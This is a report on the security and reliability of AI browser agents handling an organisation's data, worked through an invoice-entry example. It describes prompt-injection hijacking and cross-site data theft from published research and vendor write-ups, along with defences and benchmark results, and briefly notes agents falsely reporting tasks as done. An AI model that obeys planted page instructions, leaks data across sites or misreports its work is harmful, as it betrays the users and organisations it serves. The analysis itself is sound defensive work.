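# Can AI browser agents be trusted with an organisation's sensitive data?

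## What browser agents are and how they come to hold an organisation's data

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages, clicks, types and submits forms for a user. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which works on text that a person pastes in, it fetches its own text from whatever pages the task leads to and then acts on those pages. Companies sell browser agents mostly for office work that involves several systems with no other connection between them. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as places where its agent, Claude, is useful. In *New ways to navigate the AI era*, Still and Berschadski (2026) at Google suggest having an agent create a sales record in a customer database from the contents of a document.

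The data a browser agent can reach depends mainly on which sites the user is logged in to. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, usually a cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request. The site then treats every action from that browser as the user's own, so an agent working inside this logged-in session needs no password. A cookie file can therefore give access much as a password does, which is why OpenAI, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, told administrators to remind users that cookie and session files are sensitive data. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* that browsers already hold history, cookies and session data, and that an agent adds permission to act on them faster than any person could.

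### The loop, followed through one task

The software around the model, called the harness, captures the current page as text, as a screenshot or as both, and sends it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a click on a particular button. The browser performs the action, the harness captures the result, and that result joins the history which the model receives on the next round. Write $u$ for the user's instruction, $o_t$ for what the harness captures at step $t$, and $a_t$ for the action. The model, $\pi$, then chooses

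$a_t = \pi(u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$.

Some harnesses shorten or summarise old steps. Others resend everything the agent has read to the model at each new step, so text on any captured page can influence every later action.

Take an accounts clerk who receives supplier invoices by email and has to enter them in a finance portal. The clerk has signed in to both and asks the agent to enter this week's invoices. (Microsoft advertises nearly the same job. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Edge for Business* describes its example of fetching information from a supplier portal and copying it into an internal form.)

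The agent starts at the inbox. The browser loads the page with the clerk's session, so the capture can contain everything the clerk would see there, including invoices and subject lines from the personnel department, customers and perhaps the company's lawyers. The browser then sends the capture to the servers where the model runs. Products differ in what they remove first. Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat* reports that Chrome turns the page into structured text for Google's Gemini model, redacting password fields and removing content embedded from other websites before anything leaves the device. Chrome still sends other sensitive content, such as an account dashboard or a bank balance.

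The model now replies with an instruction to open the message from the first supplier. Anthropic calls this instruction a tool call and the page content that comes back a tool result. The browser clicks on the message, and the mail server records the clerk as having opened it. This time the capture holds the supplier's name and bank account number, the amounts, a contact person's telephone number and anything else in the thread, such as an argument about a discount. All of it goes to the model and into the history.

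Then the agent opens the finance portal. The landing page may list other suppliers, unpaid balances and recent payments, which the harness captures although the task doesn't need them. A single request to the model can now contain both mail and finance data, even though the browser's same-origin policy stops scripts from either website reading the other's data. When the agent types the invoice into the portal's form, the data also reaches whoever runs the portal, as the clerk intended. In a more open-ended task, the data may go to a site the user didn't expect. Google warns in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

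Many products ask the user to confirm before the agent submits the form, a step known as an approval prompt. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the preview version of its agent required user input for authentication and for the final saving and submitting. Google aims to have its agent ask before it submits web forms, sends messages or modifies data, and the agent may hand the task back to the user to finalise a payment. Anthropic gives its agent more autonomy. A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. The rest run without a prompt unless the user switches manual approval back on.

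Providers keep copies of some of the data a browser agent handles after the task ends. OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of what its agent does in Chrome, but it does store page text, screenshots, tool calls and summaries that become part of the conversation. In its documentation, OpenAI advises against sending secrets or highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task requires them and the user is present to review each prompt. Microsoft promises in *The enterprise browser for secure AI at work* that prompts, responses and files stay within the customer's tenant, its own partition of Microsoft's cloud, and that Microsoft does not train models on them. In *Gemini in Chrome*, Google makes a similar promise about training to organisations with a qualifying Workspace edition. These promises limit what a provider does with the data it receives, but the data still leaves the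 user's computer.

### Which of this data is sensitive

Sensitive data is information whose disclosure or alteration would harm the organisation or the people it concerns. Some of it is confidential, meaning the organisation limits who may see it, as with the discount in the email thread. Some is personal, meaning it relates to an identifiable individual, such as the supplier's contact or the colleague whose sick leave appears in a subject line. Some is regulated, meaning specific laws or industry rules protect it, as with patient records and payment-card numbers. One item can be all three, such as a hospital's invoice for a named patient's prosthesis.

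The risk that an agent will alter data deserves as much attention as the risk that it will leak it. If an agent changes the bank account number in a supplier's record, the next payment goes to the wrong account even though no data has leaked.

### Whose logins, and where the browser runs

Products come in four forms, and the main ones on offer in December 2026 sort as follows.

| Form | Where the browser runs | Logins within reach | Examples |
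|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The user's computer, in the browser already there | Those of the user's everyday browser | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic); ChatGPT extension for Chrome (OpenAI) |
| Built-in assistant | The user's computer | Those of the user's everyday browser | Auto browse in Chrome (Google); Copilot in Edge for Business (Microsoft) |
| Standalone AI browser | The user's computer, as a separate program | Those the user sets up in that program | Comet (Perplexity); Strawberry; the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app |
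| Cloud browser | The provider's servers | Those the user enters there | ChatGPT's cloud browser; the remote browser of Gemini Spark, Google's task agent |

The table shows where each browser runs. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all send page content to models in data centres, whichever form the product takes.

For the clerk, an extension or built-in assistant is the most convenient choice and has the widest reach, since the mail and portal are already open. Google states that auto browse can access the same sites as the user, including those the user has signed in to. Administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, however, can limit Claude to approved domains, and Microsoft built its preview so that Copilot could browse only where the organisation allowed it. Microsoft also lets Edge apply data loss prevention, software that detects sensitive data and blocks or records its transfer.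 If the clerk's employer has protected the portal that way, Copilot cannot read the page, which protects the data but also prevents Copilot from completing the task.

Copilot cannot access saved passwords. Gemini can, with permission, have Google's password manager sign in to a site without passing the password to the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not restrict what the agent reads once it is signed in.

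A standalone browser starts with no signed-in sessions. The browser in the ChatGPT app has its own browser state. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for local development, public pages and tasks that the user wants to keep inside the app, and recommends the Chrome extension for work that needs the user's existing browser. This separation is useful for research on public websites but doesn't help much with invoices, because the clerk has to sign in to mail and the portal in the standalone browser before the agent can start.

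With a cloud browser, the provider holds the session. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes signing in to two websites by hand on an iPhone and finding the logins still active when using the same cloud browser from a Mac. Gemini Spark can switch from local to remote browsing in the middle of a task. It works in the user's local Chrome while the computer is awake, but if the computer goes off it may continue in a remote browser, stopping when a website requires a login. An organisation that has approved only local browsing would need to know about this switch.

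### The products in December 2026

The available products change so quickly that an assessment may not stay valid for long. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a standalone AI browser, in October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the agent's abilities but moved them into its desktop app, with a built-in browser and a separate cloud browser. OpenAI also released the Chrome extension. The Indian Express interpreted the change as a sign that OpenAI no longer thinks users want a separate AI browser. OpenAI planned to give about 30 days' notice. A company that had spent the spring reviewing Atlas then had three successors to review, which differ in where the browser runs and whose logins it uses.

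Anthropic introduced Claude in Chrome as a pilot in 2025 and made it generally available on all paid plans on 26 August 2026, citing its own attack tests as a reason for confidence. It does not yet run on phones or in other browsers built on Chrome's engine.

In April 2026, Google opened auto browse to eligible Workspace customers in the United States, whose administrators could turn it on by policy. In July, it let Gemini Spark use the accounts a person has signed in to in Chrome, at first only in the United States (Digital Trends, *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*). Most recently, on 3 December, it extended auto browse to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Google has nonetheless called the agent experimental on its help page, and it makes users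 responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes.

Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview of the company's browser agent in May that excluded the European Economic Area. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) reported from Microsoft's Ignite conference that the general release followed in November under the name Copilot Cowork. The released version hands logins and payments to the user. Microsoft is also previewing controls that let administrators make other companies' agents use Edge for Business, each in its own window and under its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's login system. Each agent keeps the user's access rights. Microsoft plans to add logs of what each agent did, which would let an investigator tell the user's actions from the agent's.

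Smaller firms also keep entering the market. *Former Perplexity engineer launches new Polar AI browser* (Pal, July 2026) reports that Polar has raised $5.7 million to automate workplace tasks. In October, Strawberry released version 1.0 of its browser for sales, recruiting and marketing teams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams*). Those teams' files consist largely of personal data. In November, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare presented Kitesurf, a browser only for AI agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own*).

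### Mistakes, oversharing and hijacking

An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong. It might enter €15,400 instead of €1,540, or book an invoice to a supplier with a similar name. Google's list of possible errors includes clicking the wrong button, buying something without permission and reporting a task as done when it isn't.

Oversharing occurs when an agent discloses data that the task did not require, with no attacker involved. For example, the agent might paste a whole email thread into a comments field on the portal that suppliers can read, including the clerk's remarks to a colleague about the supplier's finances. The invoice may still be correct, so a check of the amounts would not reveal the disclosure.

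Hijacking requires an attacker, who in prompt injection places text or images in content the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This works because the model receives $u$ and every $o_t$ as one sequence, and only its training and the protections around it separate the clerk's request from a sentence in a stranger's email. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft email replies, and a hidden instruction in one message could make Claude forward the user's other emails to the attacker. An accounts department is an easy target because its work involves reading messages from outside the organisation.

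The same damage can have different causes. A wrong bank account number in the portal may come from a misread digit or from an attacker, and the record looks identical either way. Testing a large enough sample of ordinary tasks can estimate how often mistakes and oversharing occur. The rate of hijacking is harder to estimate this way because it depends on how hard an attacker tries, and the attacker can revise the attack after each failure.

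Each kind of evidence therefore has limits. Analysis of a browser's design can show what a hijacked agent could reach, but not how often agents are hijacked. Task benchmarks measure mistakes, usually on practice websites, and privacy experiments measure oversharing. Attack tests by developers or outsiders show how an agent withstood particular attacks, but even if none succeeded, others might. Observation of real use can reveal all of these kinds of failure, but only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Productivity studies measure what an organisation gains by accepting the risk. Laws, contracts and certificates establish who has promised what and who is responsible for a loss, but even the best contract can't stop an agent from misreading an invoice.

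## How browser agents weaken the separation between websites, and designs that restore it

Since the 1990s, browsers have kept websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin combines three parts of a page's address: the scheme (such as https), the host (the server's name) and the port (a number on that server, by default 443 for https). For a page $w$,

$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w))$.

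The browser lets a script on page $w_k$ read data belonging to page $w_s$ only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. It refuses if any part of the origin differs, so a page loaded over http cannot read the same page loaded over https. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame. A shop can embed a bank's payment page, but the shop's scripts cannot read what the customer types there.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people. An accounts clerk can choose to copy an invoice number from an email into the finance portal. An agent moves data between the same two sites without a person deciding on each transfer. The email stays in the agent's history, so the model can use it when typing into the portal. The browser doesn't block this because no script on the portal tries to read the mail site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore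 treats the agent as a new automated channel between origins. If an attacker can place an instruction on the portal page and the agent obeys it, the attacker can reach the mail as if a script on the portal were able to read it.

### What seven products let their agents read

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how far this channel was open in seven products. In late January and early February 2026, they opened small test websites that they had built on separate domains and asked each agent questions about the pages' contents. They recorded what each agent did, which can differ from what the software permits because a model may refuse a permitted action. The table gives their main results. Those for ChatGPT Atlas are from Agent Mode, the setting in which it acted on pages.

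| Product | Read embedded pages from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Read masked passwords | Typed into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, through auto browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
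| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas, Claude, Gemini and Comet could all read an embedded page from another site and type into pages, so a hijacked agent could steal data from the embedded page and send it to an attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged these four exposed. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its AI Mode received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it.

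The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas. A page they controlled got the agent to copy the contents of an embedded page into a form that went to the attacker. They also made the attack work in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying in practice, because many advertisements are embedded pages, whereas sites that hold secrets usually forbid other sites from embedding them.

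The researchers found no working injection for Claude, Gemini or Comet, but they had not tried hard to find one because they were studying what an agent could reach once hijacked. As an extension, Claude for Chrome had the extra ability to run its own code inside any page. The researchers demonstrated this by giving it the instruction themselves.

One weakness did not require injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier conversations when answering questions about a new page, so a false statement from one site could reappear later as though it came from another. If the clerk's agent once summarised a fake bank page, it might give the clerk that page's telephone number weeks later when asked how to reach the bank.

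Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied, but the researchers' later FAQ lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied. Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that Perplexity raised the same objection as OpenAI. The objection has some force, because in the basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. That is much easier than turning an agent against its user. The objection doesn't affect the findings about what each agent could read.

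Some of these results are out of date. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. Edge did well partly because Copilot could not yet type or click, but the agent Microsoft released in November can do both. If Microsoft has kept Copilot's unrestricted access to other tabs, that access would matter more now.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a more general account of how such thefts work. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat and its history, the outside servers where the model runs, the websites the user is logged in to, and the rest of the internet. Every tool an agent has moves data between zones. Opening a web page brings untrusted text into the chat, opening an inbox brings in private data, and following a link or filling in a form sends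 data out. A theft combines these steps, each of which is an ordinary part of browsing.

Trail of Bits carried out such combinations on several products, which it does not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In one case, the agent fetched personal data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it to the attacker. In another, it silently logged the user into an account belonging to the attacker, where the user might enter confidential information. Through a direct message on Instagram, an attacker could extract contact names and snippets of other messages from the same account.

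Security specialists have turned this into a rule of thumb that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from the same year, allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties. Meta's third property includes changing data as well as communicating externally, so its rule also covers an agent that alters a supplier's bank account number without leaking anything.

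The clerk's task has all three. The inbox is private, strangers write to it, and the portal accepts whatever the agent types. An organisation can remove one of them, at a price:

- Without the clerk's logins, the agent has no private data to lose, but it cannot reach the invoices either.
- If it works only on internal pages that outsiders cannot write to, an attacker has no way in. That suits an internal dashboard and rules out email.
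- If it only reads and leaves the typing to the clerk, most of the routes out close, along with most of the time saved. Even then, software has to check the addresses it opens, since a web address can itself carry data to whoever runs the site.

Trail of Bits proposes enforcing something close to this automatically, by extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and if it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. This would have blocked the theft between sites, but it would also stop the clerk's agent from sending any requests once it had read both the mail and the portal.

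### How often data crosses

Wang and colleagues measured how often an attacker on one site can obtain what an agent read on another. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has 50 pairings of a source site with a destination site. The ten kinds of source include banks, email, personnel portals and pharmacies, and the five kinds of destination imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first does an ordinary task on the source site that involves private information. It then does an ordinary task on the destination site, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write that information into the page.

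The team ran three open-source browsers 100 times per pairing, but ran Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas three times per pairing because these closed products have to be operated by hand. A run counted as a leak only if the agent's text exactly matched the data the attacker wanted. Runs in which the agent paraphrased a diagnosis or missed one digit of a card number did not count, so the figures understate the leakage in this set-up.

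The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4 and facing hand-written attacks, leaked data to the imitation Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the source site. It leaked data to the imitation form pages in 81% to 100% of runs. A likely reason for the difference is that forms exist to collect information, so an extra field for a policy number looks normal. The attacker can also own the whole form, but controls only a post or comment on Reddit. The form result is more relevant to an organisation because suppliers and customers send forms all the time.

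When an attacking model repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on the agent's responses, as an adaptive attacker would, attack success rates on the Reddit pages rose to between 31% and 73%.

The figures for the commercial products are much less precise. Three leaks in three runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, so the result for any single pairing is weak evidence. Of all 150 runs on Atlas, 99 (66%) produced leaks. That is enough to show that commercial products had not solved the problem by the first half of 2026, but not enough to rank them.

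Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS with no attacker present. They embedded a page containing private data in the destination page and had the user ask the agent to summarise everything on the page in a text box there. The private data crossed in 100% of runs, for every model and pairing they tried. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, without planted instructions, they observed no leaks. A request to summarise the whole page literally includes the embedded part, and the agent has no reason to notice that this part belongs to another origin. With separate pages, nothing in the second request calls for data from the first. The 100% result therefore applies when following the user's request literally means copying the private data, and does not show that agents routinely mix up websites.

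### SOPGuard on the invoice task

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to close the channel. It is an addition to BrowserOS that tracks where data came from and checks it before the agent writes anything. On the clerk's task, it would work as follows.

**Labelling.** The agent opens three supplier emails. SOPGuard stores the text of each in a database, together with the mail site's origin.

**Propagation.** The agent adds the three amounts and gets €4,200. This figure appears in no email, so SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items it came from. The new item $r$ then receives the origins of all of them:

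$O_r = \bigcup_{j \in J_r} O_j$,

where $J_r$ is the set of items used and $O_j$ the origins of item $j$. Here $O_r$ contains only the mail site.

**Detection.** The agent tries to type €4,200 into the portal. SOPGuard compares $O_r$ with the portal's origin, and the two differ. If the agent had been copying a supplier code from one portal page to another, the origins would have matched and SOPGuard would have allowed the typing.

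SOPGuard holds the action and shows the clerk an approval prompt that names the two sites. The agent types the figure only if the clerk approves.

A cruder design would label every new item with the origins of everything the agent had read so far. This would be safer but trigger constant prompts, even for text unrelated to the earlier site.

With SOPGuard, leakage on SOPBench fell to 0%, both with and without an attacker. BrowserOS completed as many tasks as before, within statistical error, and took 2% to 6% longer. Every transfer the user approves counts as authorised, so the 0% result depends on the user reading each prompt. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not do so reliably.

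The propagation step is the weakest part of the design, because the same model that an attacker is trying to fool also decides where the data came from. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 identified the data's origin well, and their labels had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then attacked this step directly, but their attacks raised the leak rate only slightly and took many more attempts. They accept that stronger attacks may exist.

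SOPGuard also suits the invoice task poorly. To fill in each field the clerk wants, the agent has to move data from the mail site to the portal, so SOPGuard may prompt every time. The prompt would look much the same if the agent were about to paste the clerk's private remarks about the supplier into a comments field, because those also come from the mail site.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

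*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong aim. In the paper's view, the policy isn't sufficient, because an agent can post confidential account details in a public comment on the same site, much as in the Instagram case. It also isn't necessary, because many legitimate tasks move data between sites. The researchers, from Microsoft, the Austrian institute ISTA and the German centre CISPA, instead propose tracking who may influence an action and who may receive a piece of data.

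The idea builds on a pattern with two models, one that plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but cannot act. Placeholders let the planning model pass along what the reading model extracts, without seeing it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, adds rules about where the extracted text may be sent.

For the clerk, CaMeL's planning model would receive only the request and write a short program to get this week's supplier emails, extract the name and amount from each, and enter them in the portal. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every action. A hidden sentence in an email cannot add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the result as a policy layer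 that works without access to the model's internals. It also notes that it is hard to prove in advance where data can flow, because the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, a flexible language.

CaMeL suits tools with one well-defined effect, such as sending an email. In a browser, a click may follow a link or delete an account, and the harness cannot determine which beforehand. A shop's page may also mix the shop's own text with strangers' reviews. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) addresses this mixing by replacing the strangers' text with placeholders such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page, so an instruction in a review never reaches the agent.

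SPIDES, designed by Zverev and colleagues, also hides confidential items. It relies on website operators to mark which parts of a page are trustworthy and which sites may receive each item. The agent can ask to see a hidden item, but from then on the harness treats the whole session as influenced by that item and requires approval for actions that could do harm.

To test these designs, the team built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For 50 of the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose the acting model's next actions once the attacker's text reached it. Under that assumption, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard and none against SPIDES. The SOPGuard figure is consistent with the 0% from Wang and colleagues because it includes attacks within a single site and harmful actions that move no data between sites, neither of which SOPGuard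 was built to stop. Each team wrote the benchmark on which its own design scored perfectly.

Masking alone stopped every planted instruction, but 43% to 63% of attempts succeeded in the six attacks that planted false data instead. In these, the reading model passed on the false value and the agent acted on it. An attacker could use a forged invoice to plant a false bank account number in this way.

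SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its completion rate was about five percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The test also assumed that the user always recognised an unsafe request. The bigger obstacle is that every operator has to add the marking and keep it correct. In the clerk's task, the mail service would have to list the finance portal as a permitted recipient. Otherwise, the clerk would be asked to approve the transfer.

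### Chrome's design

Google has built some of these ideas into Chrome without requiring anything from websites. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planning model reads untrusted pages, so an attacker may still influence it. Chrome places its protections around that model.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw page content, which keeps an attacker's text from reaching it directly. Parker says the design was partly inspired by the two-model pattern and CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, though, the critic relies on a model's judgement rather than fixed rules.

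Chrome also limits which sites the agent can reach. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins without access to untrusted page content. The full design has one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Chrome's first version tracked only the second list, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found weeks later that Gemini still read embedded pages from other sites. A fixed check also restricts the addresses the model composes to known public ones, so the agent cannot hide data in a link.

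Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list. Its approval prompts for payments and messages are less certain to appear, because software must first recognise that the agent is about to pay or send something.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) restated this design for business customers in August and added data loss prevention that applies to agents as it does to employees. Its examples of suitable work include collecting and reconciling invoices from several billing platforms. On that task, the limit on sites would keep a hijacked agent out of the personnel system, but it would not separate mail from the portal, because the task needs both. The critic would have trouble catching a false bank account number, because the clerk asked the agent to enter an account number in the portal and the critic has no access to the invoice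 to compare. Neither Google post reports how often the critic stops a hijacked agent.

### Can injection be eliminated inside the model?

All these designs assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports that assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem with queries that mark the typed text as data, so the database never executes it. A language model has no equivalent because it receives instructions and page content as one sequence. Training it to favour the user's instructions makes it less likely to obey an attacker but doesn't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. OpenAI has a commercial reason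 to hope otherwise, but it largely agrees, and *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the problem as unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The argument is good, but it concerns only current models, and researchers are working on architectures that process instructions and data separately. It also rules out only a guarantee. The rate of successful attacks could still be very low, and only attack tests can show how low. Filters that look for injected text have not provided that guarantee either. Of the five that Wang and colleagues tested, WebSentinel missed at most 1% of contaminated pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean ones, while BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of contaminated pages.

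In another way, the argument is too optimistic, because even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the forged invoice. The invoice contains a wrong account number but no instruction, and an agent that enters the number is doing what the clerk wanted. For some requests, the separation is also impossible to define. If the clerk says "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", the suppliers' emails are the instructions.

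The usual reply is that the surrounding system can limit the damage even when the model fails. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker whom some callers will deceive, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. OpenAI's example of such a limit for agents is a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows it to the user. OpenAI says its link check is meant to stop data leaking unnoticed through a web address, and does not establish that a page is truthful or safe.

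The SPIDES results are the best evidence for this reply, since the design held even when the attacker controlled the model's output. The SOPGuard results under the same test show that the choice of limit matters a great deal, because a rule that covers only transfers between sites leaves everything else unrestricted. A limit can also leave the decision to a person, who may get it wrong.

The NCSC author suggests judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable by working out the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent uses the clerk's own login, the attacker might be able to read the whole inbox, change any supplier's bank details and perhaps release a payment. If the agent instead had an account that could draft invoices but not edit bank details or approve payments, the attacker could do much less in the portal, even if the model were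 completely fooled. The inbox would still need its own limit, such as a separate mailbox that receives only invoices.

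## How often browser agents complete a task correctly, and how consistently

A separate mailbox and a restricted account limit what an attacker could do through the clerk's agent, but they don't stop the agent from entering €1,540 as €15,400 by mistake. To estimate how often agents make mistakes, researchers run them on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and count the successes. The best agents now complete nearly all short tasks on public websites and roughly half of the tasks in several benchmarks of longer work. To apply these figures to the clerk's work, we need to know how the researchers define success and whether an agent that enters an invoice correctly on Monday will do so again on Tuesday.

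### How researchers decide that a task succeeded

When researchers host the test websites themselves, a program can inspect the sites after the agent has finished. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, works this way. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) describes running 174 WebArena tasks on six sites, with every site reset before each run so that one run's changes could not affect the next. GPT-5.5 judged the answers whose wording could vary.

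For the clerk's task, a final-state check would look for a new invoice with the right supplier, amount and account number. Such a check is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only what it was written to look for. If the agent also pasted the whole email thread into the comments field, the run would still pass. The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a customer service simulation, but dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. Measured accuracy rose markedly on the remaining tasks.

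Some benchmarks compare the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) explains that the original Mind2Web doesn't use a live browser and counts a task as successful only if every step matches the recording. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) notes that web applications often offer several valid ways to reach the same goal. Under Mind2Web's rule, an agent that finds a supplier through the search box fails if the person in the recording used the menu.

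Researchers can't reset a live website or inspect its database, so people or a model judge each run from screenshots and a list of the agent's actions. People are slow and don't always agree. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two people scored the same 72 parts of agents' work. Their agreement was 0.642, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model grader, GPT-5.4, agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other, at 0.628.

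WebJudge, the usual model grader for the live-web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, agrees with people on about 85% to 87% of runs, according to *WebRetriever* (2026). The same paper presents a grader that reaches 97% agreement by also examining the requests the page sent to its server, which show whether a search filter took effect even when a screenshot doesn't.

Grading errors can partly cancel out. *StructAgent* (2026) checked a model grader against human labels on 150 tasks and found that it had passed 7 failures and failed 14 successes. The grader misjudged 14% of the tasks, but its estimate of the overall success rate was off by only 4.7 percentage points. That is accurate enough for comparing agents. The grader would be a poor way to decide which of the clerk's invoices to recheck, because nobody would look at the failures it had passed.

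The score for the same finished work on the live web can also fall over time. Huang and colleagues graded the same work three times, each time checking its claims against the current version of the pages it cited. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because prices, availability and other details had changed.

### Scores in 2026

Most figures in the table come from *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), maintained by Yutori, a company that makes web agents. The EverydayBench result comes from Huang and colleagues, and the OSWorld 2.0 result comes from Steel.dev, which runs another leaderboard. All five scores count only tasks that met the benchmark's full standard for success.

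| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Errands on 136 live websites | 300 | 97.7% (Hark, August) |
| OSWorld-Verified | Work with desktop programs and files | 369 | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent, August) |
| MyPCBench | Personal-assistant tasks in logged-in accounts | 184 | 62.0% (Claude Opus 4.8, July) |
| EverydayBench | Research, comparison and planning on the live web | 77 | 54.5% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, November) |
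| OSWorld 2.0 | Long workflows across web and desktop applications | 108 | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, September) |

Agents have nearly solved the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, with human graders finding about seven failures in 300 tasks. Most of the tasks are short, though. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) reports that 226 took people ten steps or fewer and 74 took more. On OSWorld-Verified, the leading agents have passed the human baseline of 72.4% reported in gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, but they may not outperform a clerk who uses the same finance portal every week and knows which suppliers have similar names.

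MyPCBench is closer to the clerk's situation because the agent works inside accounts that are already logged in. AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, is also relevant. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed AutomationBench scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 18.1% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is so fast that a score from the spring is a poor guide to a product bought in December. Anthropic has already twice replaced the model with the leading MyPCBench score.

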